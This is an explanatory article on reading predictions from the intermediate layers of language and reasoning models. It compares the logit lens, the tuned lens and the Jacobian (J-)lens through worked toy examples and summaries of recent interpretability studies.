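# Predictions in the intermediate layers of reasoning models: what layerwise readouts show

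## What does it mean to read a prediction from a middle layer?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. The text passes through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model, and training scores only the output of the last one. Researchers can still decode the layers in between, and the words they get often look like drafts of the final prediction. They now do this with reasoning models too, which write out long workings before they answer. How much the resulting charts reveal about a model's thinking depends on what the decoding step does, and on what "prediction" can mean for a layer that isn't required to produce one.

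### From text to a predicted token

Text enters the network as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In *PatchLens* (2026), Lincroft, Chan and colleagues give the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The network looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, a vector of 2,880 numbers for each input token, and 36 layers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

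Each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them, in two steps. An attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens (never later ones), and a feedforward step then works on each token's vector alone. Neither step overwrites the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. After layer l it is

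h_l = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_l

where h_0 is the vector from the initial lookup and u_k is whatever layer k added. A layer's contribution therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly this, clearing space for others. At the bottom of the stack the vector encodes little more than which token sits at that position. At the top, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study from Anthropic, one matrix multiplication is enough to get a prediction of the next token out of it. So somewhere on the way up, a vector about the present token turns into a vector about the following one.

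Getting from the last vector to probabilities takes a final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, then the unembedding, then the softmax. The unembedding is a matrix, W_U, with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

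p(token i) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)

Software then picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The model writes a chain of thought through the same loop, producing intermediate steps in ordinary words before or along with its answer. A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before answering. Such systems became mainstream after January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The smaller of the two, gpt-oss-20b, writes on average more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition. It has 24 layers, so one AIME problem produces roughly half a million residual-stream vectors, and the network itself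 turns only the top-layer vector at each position into a prediction.

### Applying the last step early

In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist tried the last step on all the others. The post, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), took vectors from the middle of OpenAI's GPT-2 and put them through the model's own output stage, to see whether the result made sense as words. This is the logit lens:

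p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

The formula uses only parts the model already has, and the only change is that h_l comes from layer l instead of the last layer. It includes the normalisation because the unembedding was trained on normalised vectors, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains. Papers do not always write this step out. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as softmax(W_U h_l), which may only be shorthand, but leaving the normalisation out of the computation would give different probabilities.

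It is a little surprising that this works, because a network could do the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating the vector into new coordinates at each layer. The output stage would then produce nonsense from every layer but the last. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why this does not happen. Layers add to a running sum, so keeping the same coordinates is the easy default, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons are plausible but guarantee nothing, and the logit lens does give nonsense at the lower layers of many models. Researchers have since built two alternatives to address this: a tuned lens, which applies a trained correction for each layer, and a Jacobian lens, which uses each layer's average effect on later outputs.

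A prediction read from a middle layer is usually interpreted as what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer, as the interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) defines it more precisely as the model's prediction on the assumption that the remaining layers add nothing to the residual stream. This definition is better because it makes the assumption explicit. In normal operation the remaining layers always add something, and ordinary training does not train a middle layer, such as layer 12, to make its own prediction. "Intermediate prediction" is a convenient name for the distribution that a lens gives at such a layer, but the network does not output that distribution.

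### A model with two dimensions

We can work through the arithmetic by hand with an invented model that has two-number vectors, a three-token vocabulary and no normalisation. The text so far is "2x + 3 = 7, so 2x =". The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "2", (0, 1) for "4" and (−1, 0) for "x".

Suppose an early layer leaves the vector (2, 0.5) at the last position. The score for "2" is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0.5 = 2. The same calculation gives 0.5 for "4" and −2 for "x". Raising e to these powers gives about 7.39, 1.65 and 0.14, which total 9.17, so "2" gets a probability of 7.39 / 9.17, or 81%. The later layers then add (−1, 2.5), which makes the vector (1, 3).

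| | Vector | "2" | "4" | "x" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | (2, 0.5) | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Last layer | (1, 3) | 12% | 87% | 2% |

(The bottom row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) The later layers cancelled only half of the early lean towards "2", so "2" still has 12% at the end. They made "4" the top prediction by adding more in its direction.

The example also shows what normalisation is for. If the early vector were twice as long, (4, 1), it would point the same way and rank the tokens in the same order, but "2" would get 95% instead of 81%. Without normalisation, a lens can show confidence rising from layer to layer merely because the vectors get longer.

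### How to read the chart

A lens chart repeats this calculation at every layer and every position. Usually each column is a token of the text and each row is a layer, with the input at the bottom and the model's actual prediction at the top. Each cell shows the most probable token. Lincroft and colleagues instead use rows for tokens and columns for layers, so it helps to check the axis labels first.

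The word in each cell is a candidate for the *next* token. Above the final "=" of the invented example, a low cell would show "2" and the top cell "4". Every token of the prompt has predictions above it, even when the prompt already contains the next word. When Lincroft and colleagues gave a logit lens tutorial to thirteen philosophy graduate students, participants were confused to find predictions at every position, not just the last, and had trouble connecting the heatmap with the residual stream.

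Depending on the chart, each cell's colour can show the probability of the top token, the rank of a chosen token, or the entropy of the distribution, meaning how spread out it is. Chen and colleagues colour a passage from gpt-oss-120b by how far each layer's distribution is from the last layer's, so colour there shows disagreement with the final prediction, not confidence. The printed token alone leaves out much of the distribution. In the invented example, "4" already has a probability of 18% at the early layer, but a chart of top tokens doesn't show it. nostalgebraist called the top-token view reductive for this reason and added charts of the rank each layer gives to the final layer's top token.

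A cell can depend on cells below it in its own column and, through attention, on lower cells in the columns to its left. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) built a viewer that lets a user edit any cell. Because of this dependence, they see an edit change only higher cells in the same column and in columns to its right.

In a reasoning trace, "early" can mean a few layers into the computation of one token, or thousands of tokens before the answer. A prediction that settles early in one sense need not settle early in the other.

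### Two things called belief

nostalgebraist described the logit lens as focusing on what GPT "believes" after each step of processing, with the quotation marks in place, and meant by this a guess at the very next token. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, use the word for the model's final answer, which may be thousands of tokens away. They trained probes, small classifiers that take hidden vectors as input, to work out from a partial reasoning trace which of four options DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b would end up choosing. Probes that looked at a single token's vector stayed near chance. The ones that succeeded pooled vectors from the whole trace so far. Belief in this sense need not sit in any one cell of a lens chart.

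After "so 2x =", the correct next token is "4", but the solution to the problem is x = 2. If the lens gives "2" a probability of 81% at an early layer, that prediction matches the solution rather than the next token. The match may be a coincidence, since "2" also appears twice in the text as part of "2x" and could be carried over from the input. The 81% alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

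Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested how well probes could read the upcoming name and the final answer from the same positions in real models. They used puzzles with several named candidates and chose cases where the model wrote a wrong candidate's name before reaching the correct answer. A probe on Qwen3.5-4B's hidden vector at the token just before the first wrong name recovered that name 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%). A probe of the same design, trained to find the final answer, succeeded 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). Someone who saw only a clear candidate in that vector could easily have mistaken it for the model's decision. On multiple-choice questions, however, with a different probe and Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, Han and colleagues found the final answer much easier to read than the upcoming one.

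A lens can also show a word that is neither the next token nor the final answer. Zahedi and colleagues gave the small model Gemma-3-4B the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the last position, the Jacobian lens gave "Texas" at layer 25 and "Austin" at higher layers. "Texas" is an intermediate value that a person would need to reach the answer, but the readout alone doesn't show whether the model needed it.

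### Three tests for a reading

*Is the content readable above a control?* Some words turn up in a readout whatever the problem is, so a reading needs a control for comparison. Suppose the invented model's early layer also gave "2" 81% after "2x + 3 = 11, so 2x =", where the next token should be "8" and the solution is 4. That reading would reflect the "2" on the page, not the equation. Han and colleagues ran one control with scrambled labels and another at random positions in the trace, and the probe's success fell to around chance in both. For K candidates, they set the baseline at one in K − 1 instead of one in K, because a probe for the upcoming wrong candidate could gain a little by learning to avoid the right one.

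Failing to find information in a layer is weaker evidence than finding it. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for antonyms and found that through much of the network, the Jacobian lens often read the key word's cell as formatting symbols. Yet when they replaced the whole cell with its counterpart from a prompt about a different word, the model gave that other word's antonym 80% of the time, so the cell held information that the lens didn't show. Researchers can partly address this problem by planting a signal and checking that their method finds it. Han and colleagues' probe still detected an artificial final-answer signal at a tenth of its full strength, but this shows only that the probe can detect signals of that kind.

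*Does it resemble the prediction that the model goes on to make?* To answer this, researchers compare the distribution at a middle layer with the one at the last layer of the same column. The crudest test is whether the top tokens match. Finer tests use the middle-layer rank of the final top token or a distance between the whole distributions, and the tests can disagree. Chen and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which with logarithms to base 2 runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. They count a layer as close enough to the final prediction at 0.5 or below. The two rows of the table above are a little under 0.4 apart, so by that standard the invented model had already settled at the early layer, even though "2" was on top at 81% and the final top token was at 18%. Whether a paper counts a prediction as settled therefore depends on its choice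 of measure and cutoff.

Resemblance to the final prediction is a good test for a readout that is supposed to be a guess at the next token, but not for "Texas", which should differ from the final prediction if it is a step toward it.

*Does changing it change the output?* This test checks for causation, which the other two do not. In the standard experiment, called patching, the experimenter copies a hidden vector from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the vector at one layer and position with the vector from the same place in the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that vector was enough to change the answer. Narrower edits swap only the part of a vector that a lens decodes as a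 given word.

We can run this test on the invented model by hand. Deleting the lean towards "2" from the early vector leaves (0, 0.5). If the later layers still add (−1, 2.5), the final vector is (−1, 3) and "4" gets 87%, exactly as before. In that case, the model did not use the "2" to reach "4", even though the "2" was strongly readable. If the later layers had needed the "2" to work out the "4", they would have added something else and the output would have changed.

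Edits also need a control, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb a network. Zahedi and colleagues compare their edits with random changes of the same size. In their two-hop questions, which are like the Dallas example, the state or country can be read both at the city's token and at the last position before the answer. Editing it at the city's token can redirect the answer. But they found that the model does not use it at the last position, where "Texas" appears just below "Austin" in the same column and looks most like an intermediate step in reasoning.

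## How do the different lenses turn a hidden state into words?

The words in a lens chart depend on the lens as well as on the model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked a Claude model a question that leads through "Mars" to the answer "red", then decoded the same vectors with three lenses. The Jacobian lens, which the team introduced in July 2026, produced "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens produced "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, where layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth. The tuned lens produced "red" from layer 38 onwards. A reader could conclude from the tuned-lens chart alone that the model had its answer before the halfway point, or from the Jacobian-lens chart alone that it worked out the planet first.

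All three lenses finish with the model's own normalisation and unembedding. They differ in what they do to the vector beforehand:

Logit lens: softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

Tuned lens: softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

J-lens: softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

A_l and J_l are square matrices with one row and one column for each number in the hidden state, and b_l is a vector. What a readout means depends on how the entries of A_l, J_l and b_l are obtained.

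### The logit lens fits nothing

The logit lens needs no data or training. It relies on the remaining layers adding little on average and on all layers using the same coordinates, but ordinary model training does not enforce either condition.

The logit lens failed on several open models from the early 2020s. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The hidden states in those layers may well still encode the current token, but the lens's output doesn't show a prediction of the next one.

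Even where logit-lens readouts make sense, they are systematically biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the last layer. If the lens gives a word 1% on average and the last layer gives it 5%, we can predict that the word's probability will tend to rise in later layers. They measured the gap between the two sets of averages as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from one distribution with a code built for another. The gap was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size. They concluded that a series of logit-lens readouts can't be interpreted as a belief that updates on evidence, because a rational agent's beliefs should not move in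 a predictable direction.

### The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer

Belrose and colleagues handle the two conditions separately. They add a constant vector b_l to stand in for what the remaining layers usually add, rather than setting that contribution to zero. To handle changing coordinates, they multiply by a matrix A_l. They had found that the covariance of the hidden vectors (which numbers vary together, and by how much) differs more between layers that are further apart. A few outlier dimensions with very large variance also appear partway through the model, two of them at layer 4 in Pythia 12B. Together, the matrix and the constant form an affine map, and the tuned lens has one such map per layer.

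To fit it, they freeze the model and adjust A_l and b_l to minimise

KL(final-layer distribution ‖ tuned-lens distribution)

averaged over ordinary text. The targets are the model's own predictions, not the tokens that actually came next, so the lens gains nothing by learning facts that the model lacks. Each map starts as the identity, which makes it a logit lens, and trains for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 65 million tokens in total. Where they could, the researchers took this text from the validation part of the model's own pretraining data.

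The tuned lens predicts the model's final output much better than the logit lens does. Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 is as bad as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout, much less bias, and results that varied less between independently trained models. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. At worst, it was 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than a lens trained on Vicuna. This is encouraging for reusing a base model's lens, but a 2023 chat model is a weak test of whether lenses still work after reasoning training.

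These improvements are weaker evidence about the model than they look. The training objective rewards low bias, so a smooth, unbiased series of tuned-lens readouts doesn't show that the model updates a belief in an orderly way. In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, Gurnee and colleagues found that A_l was close to the identity and that almost all of the tuned lens's advantage came from b_l. When they removed b_l, the divergence between the tuned lens and the logit lens fell to nearly zero. Since b_l is the same for every text, the tuned lens does better at those depths by predicting what usually comes next. Its lower perplexity there is not evidence that the vector contains a prediction about this particular text.

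### Why a trained lens can skip ahead

At the last layer of the Mars question, the model gives "red" a high probability and "Mars" almost none. If a lens gave half of its probability to "Mars" and divided the other half in the same proportions as the final distribution, every other token would have half its final probability, and the KL divergence would be one bit. The training objective therefore penalises the tuned lens for showing an intermediate value, even when the vector clearly contains it.

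The objective also rewards any correlation that helps to predict the output. Suppose one number in an early vector is 1 when the text is about Mars and 0 otherwise, but later layers work out "red" entirely from another token's vector. Changing this number would then not affect "red". But if the final score for "red" averages 2 in texts about Mars and 0 elsewhere, the best-fitting line has a slope of 2, and a trained lens will still turn the number into "red". Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens does something like this in Claude, picking up early signs of what kind of token is coming and giving the most likely token of that kind from then on. The intermediate word "Mars" still sometimes appeared further down the tuned lens's ranking, where a chart of top tokens wouldn't show it.

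### The J-lens measures an average effect

The J-lens is built from derivatives instead of predictions. Suppose we change the vector at layer l and position t by a tiny amount and let the rest of the network run. The final-layer vectors change slightly at position t and, through attention, at every later position t′. A Jacobian is a table of these responses. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the j-th number at layer l. Gurnee and colleagues define

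J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t)

where the average runs over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. Software computes the derivatives by backpropagation, with one backward pass per prompt for each number in the vector. This produces one matrix per layer, which stays fixed for every text that researchers later read with it.

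The published pseudocode and *REVEAL* (2026) both sum the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. With prompts of equal length, this only multiplies J_l by a constant (64.5 for 128 tokens), which the normalisation removes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team also measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

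The logit lens is a special case of the J-lens. The running sum carries a change to h_l directly to the final vector at the same position, which contributes the identity matrix I to J_l. The change also affects what the remaining layers add, but the logit lens ignores this indirect effect. If J_l = I, the J-lens formula becomes softmax(W_U · norm(h_l)), which is the logit lens. The post *J-Lens*, by a self-described beginner who rebuilt the method for GPT-2, confirmed that the two outputs were identical in this case. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the lenses also agree at the last layer, because no layers remain after it.

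Averaging over prompts is meant to separate what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say from how the model uses it in one context. In the invented model from the previous section, the early vector was (2, 0.5), where the first number favours "2" and the second favours "4". Suppose that after "so 2x =" the later layers use the first number to make "4" more likely, while in some other text they use it to make "4" less likely.

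| | Rows of the Jacobian | Result for (2, 0.5) | "2" | "4" | "x" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "so 2x =" | (0.5, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 2.5) | 18% | 80% | 2% |
| In the other text | (0.5, 0) and (−1, 1) | (1, −1.5) | 82% | 7% | 11% |
| Average of the two | (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 57% | 35% | 8% |

The effect of the "2" on "4" depends on context, so it cancels out in the average matrix, while the effect on "2" remains. The J-lens therefore reads out "2" even in the text where later layers turn it into a "4". This makes the J-lens useful for finding an intermediate step but a poor guide to the next token.

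### What the model may say later

Averaging over later positions also changes what the readout means. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains this with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model retrieves "basketball" along with other facts about him, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens based only on the next token is therefore unlikely to show it. The J-lens also counts effects on later tokens, so a direction that makes the model likelier to write "basketball" ten tokens later can contribute to that word's score.

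A high score for "basketball" therefore means that, across ordinary texts, a vector like this one tends to make the model more likely to write "basketball" now or later. The model may never write it in this particular text, so the J-lens is poor at predicting even later tokens, at least in small models. In the GPT-2 replication, it did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, though, so this result may not generalize to larger models.

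When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the derivatives to a single position, leaving out the effect on later positions, their quantitative tests showed only a mild improvement over the logit lens, according to the review. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar split on Qwen3-8B, counting the cells, over all layers and positions, in which a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. On two-step factual questions, a J-lens fitted only on later positions scored 16.8, one fitted only on the same position scored 13.3, and the full lens scored 16.6. But averaged over six kinds of task, the later-positions lens scored 15.0, the same-position lens 17.1, and the full lens 18.7. So later positions seem to matter most for facts that the model looks up and uses afterwards.

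*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, applies the logit lens and the J-lens to Gemma-3-4B, a model with 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens showed the unnamed animal earlier than the logit lens did. In the middle layers, the logit lens gave possible continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". It showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The J-lens gave "spiders" at layer 21, ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, and gave "legs" and "claws" at layer 25.

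Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses more systematically on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. They checked how highly each lens ranked this concept at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and word associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, order of operations, rhymes and typos. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost none of the concepts in the association and rhyme sets, where the next token was just a full stop or a line break.

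These tests suit the J-lens, since the right answer was never the model's next token. When the researchers scored agreement with the model's next-token distribution, the tuned lens did best at every depth and the J-lens did worst, falling below even the logit lens through most of the network. The J-lens's advantage can also be small outside Anthropic's models. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that on Minerva-7B, the J-lens detected suppressed tokens in slightly more cases than the logit lens at every range of depths, such as 25 against 21 between 61% and 94% of the way up the network. I would not discard the logit lens on this evidence, and Gurnee and colleagues don't either, because they found that it captures much of the same structure as the J-lens, though less reliably in earlier layers.

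### One matrix in place of many layers

A Jacobian describes small changes exactly and large ones only approximately. The J-lens multiplies a whole vector by a matrix of slopes, as if the remaining layers formed a straight line, and it uses the same slopes for every text. Yan and colleagues analysed the resulting error. Even the best straight line misses the curvature of the later layers, and the average slope may differ from the slope of that line.

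They show that the two slopes are equal if the hidden vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution:

average Jacobian = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the matrix that least-squares regression would give. To see why the condition matters, take f(h) = h³, where h is a single number. If h follows a standard normal distribution, the average slope of f and the slope of the least-squares line are both 3. If h is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the least-squares line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is 1. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both kinds of error are smaller in layers closer to the output. They suggest this explains why J-lens readouts are noisy in early layers.

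Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that hidden vectors are non-Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. I think this is a serious problem for treating the J-lens as an approximate regression. The identity also treats the final vector as a function of only the vector being read, but in a transformer other positions contribute too. In the Mars example above, regression gave a slope of 2 while the derivative was 0, because "red" came from another token. If regression and the average Jacobian were nearly the same in practice, it would be hard to explain why lenses built on them disagree so much through the middle layers.

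Some of the early-layer noise comes from the lens itself. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether early layers contain little that the model could put into words, or whether the J-lens fails to read it. The post *R-lens* describes a version that leaves the model unchanged but modifies the backward pass, for example by treating the scale factor in each normalisation as a constant, so that fewer errors build up over the layers. On the token "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens showed it at layer 14. The benefit grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested. Early layers therefore probably do contain some such content. However, the modified backward pass no longer computes the true derivative, so an R-lens score is not strictly the effect of a small change on the output.

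### What disappears in the average

An average of many Jacobians may not resemble any of them, as the invented example showed. Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions survive. The strength of the lens's response to a direction v is

‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer. The factors ρ_τ(v) and ρ_c(v) run from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent that effect is across later tokens and across contexts, respectively. A document's topic affects many later words in a similar way, so its ρ_τ is high. Grammatical information that changes with every word has a low ρ_τ, because its effects on different positions cancel. In the invented model, the lean from "2" towards "4" cancelled across contexts instead.

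They tested the theory on two-layer transformers that tracked three hidden variables in artificial sequences. The J-lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in almost every run. If the same holds for large models, the J-lens will tend to understate information that matters for only one token, such as a digit that the model copies once. It can still read some intermediate results in arithmetic, so it would not miss such information entirely. But a bias towards lasting content could make local symbols in early layers look scarcer than they are. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of ω-J-lenses, which weight later positions in a repeating pattern to pick out faster-changing content, but they have tried these only on toy models.

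Other researchers still average the Jacobians but are more selective about what they include. Yan and colleagues found that a small minority of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total size. When they kept only the largest 20% of pairs, their count of cells containing the intermediate concept rose from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only 1% reduced it to 16.5. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately within each, and combines the results with learned weights. Using more data for a plain average helps less than one might expect, since Gurnee and colleagues' J-lens already beat the other two lenses when they fitted it on ten prompts.

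### Concepts longer than one token

All three lenses can only rank entries in the model's vocabulary. If a concept takes several tokens to write, a reader sees at most part of it. In one transcript about blackmail, the J-lens gave "black", which could just as easily be the start of "black hole" or "black coffee". Adding the directions for individual tokens doesn't solve this, since "black hole" and "hole black" would then have the same representation.

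Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions, a template lens and an oracle lens. For the template lens, they took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write passages that stop just before each word would appear. They averaged the model's vectors at those stopping points, subtracted the average for other words, and corrected for covariance. This lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got sharply worse on longer words. But the templates come from points where the model is about to produce a word, so the lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The oracle lens can produce free-form phrases without a word list, but it requires training two more models.

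Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, describe Concept Lens, a less compute-intensive method. They take highly ranked tokens such as "black" from an existing lens and let the model complete them into phrases, with the original prompt as context. They then place each phrase in a fixed, unrelated text, record the vectors it produces there, and compare these with the vector they want to read. On 2,400 questions for each of five models, the correct hidden phrase was among the top ten readouts 36.6% of the time when they started from the J-lens and 54.5% when they started from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens.

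Most failures occurred because the right phrase was never among the candidates. When Gong and colleagues added it by hand, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases. The successes also call for a little caution, because the models could complete 89.9% of the phrases when given the prompt and the correct first token. A good candidate therefore shows that the model can infer the concept from the text. Only the later comparison with the hidden vector is evidence of whether the concept was present at that layer.

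Longer phrases still leave out how concepts relate to each other. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has connected the number to the animal.

### Which lens for which question?

| | What it can answer | What it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | What would the output stage predict if the remaining layers added nothing? | Whether an unreadable layer lacks the information or stores it in different coordinates |
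| Tuned lens | How well can an affine map predict the model's next-token distribution from this layer? | Which intermediate steps lead to that prediction |
| J-lens | Which tokens does a vector like this make likelier, now or later, across ordinary texts? | What the model will say next in this text |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* says the J-lens aims to show what a model is computing internally, while the other two lenses estimate its next token. That describes the aim fairly, but the J-lens score measures an average influence on output, not whether the model used "Mars" in a given prompt.

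The choice of lens also affects measurements of the model, such as how early a prediction settles. Chen and colleagues test for settling by comparing logit-lens distributions with the final one. A tuned lens is trained to reduce the difference between these distributions, so it would tend to make the same tokens settle earlier.

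## Do middle layers hold a guess at the next token?

In GPT-2, the middle layers usually hold a guess at the next token. nostalgebraist's 2020 post *interpreting GPT* applies the logit lens to the largest, 48-layer version of the model as it processes the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the lowest layers, the lens sometimes gives nonsense. In higher layers, it gives words of roughly the right kind, such as the right part of speech, and then better candidates. nostalgebraist judged that GPT-2 has a "pretty good guess" somewhere in the middle and that later layers refine it, though some tokens skip one of these phases.

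Many of the wrong guesses make sense. After "GPT-3, an", the lens showed "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", it completed the word first as "autoreceptor" and later, correctly, as "autoregressive". Later guesses are not always better. After "model with 175", where the abstract has "billion", the lens gave "million", which is the right kind of word, and then settled on a comma.

Some predictions appear only in late layers, even when a reader would find the next token obvious. One of nostalgebraist's test texts contains the words "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" again, but the lens shows it only in the very last layers. The network must keep track of the word somewhere to copy it, so a middle layer may hold what the model needs even when the lens shows no guess there.

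nostalgebraist at first concluded that the input token vanishes after a single layer, because the readout there was already closer to the final prediction than to the input. Readers suggested measuring each layer's divergence from the input instead, and the jump turned out to be much smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257.

A good rank in an early layer can also have little to do with the text. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that in GPT-2 small, the logit lens gave the model's eventual top token a median rank between 1 and 43 throughout the network. But GPT-2's output stage adds a fixed amount to each token's score, and these amounts correlate with how common the tokens are (r = 0.656). Subtracting these amounts worsened the median rank at the lowest layer from 43 to 910. Much of the apparent early guess therefore came from a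 fixed bias toward common tokens.

### Common words come first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measured the refinement that nostalgebraist had described. They gave GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B passages from English Wikipedia, cut off at random points, and decoded every layer with a tuned lens. They also sorted each model's vocabulary by frequency. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

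At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens accounted for more than 75% of the lens's top guesses, compared with 33% at the last layer. The share from tokens outside the most common thousand rose roughly fourfold, from about 10%. By the final layer, the model had replaced about 80% of the first-layer guesses from the top ten tokens and nearly all of those from outside the top thousand.

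Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". An early layer's best guess is a common word because there have been few attention steps to gather context, and the middle feedforward layers, where models seem to store many facts, come later.

Models do fall back on common words when the text itself gives them little to go on. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single direction in the unembedding that encodes how often each token occurs in ordinary text. By measuring how far the final vector points along it, they could split a prediction into two factors:

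p(token | context) ∝ p(token in ordinary text)^λ · L(token, context)

L is the context's contribution, and λ is the weight on plain frequency, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted in full). In Llama-3.2-3B, λ was low after "In the Louvre, we can find the" and higher after "In this world, we can find the". When the researchers joined two unrelated Wikipedia articles, λ jumped at the join and then fell over the following tokens.

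This makes the explanation from Gupta and colleagues plausible, but Liu and colleagues measured λ only at the last layer, and a fully processed vector from a vague text differs from a barely processed vector from an informative one. Their results also show that the preference for common tokens can persist to the output. In a word problem about sharing cookies at a birthday party, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then left out the host. The word "invited", which leads to the correct answer, had a probability of 16% but ranked below the comma and the word "and". Reducing λ to 65% of its value made "invited" the top-ranked token.

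### Does the preference come from the lens?

When Gupta and colleagues repeated their analysis with the logit lens, the preference for common tokens disappeared, and tokens outside the most common thousand dominated the early layers. The researchers attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode those layers. Their explanation is reasonable, because nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside the top thousand and a scrambled readout will usually pick tokens from that group. But the finding then depends on the tuned lens, which learns to predict common tokens whenever the vector contains no better information.

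The researchers tested in two ways whether the lens gives common tokens extra probability. They first compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average at the final layer. These averages matched closely, so they concluded that the lens does not favor common tokens.

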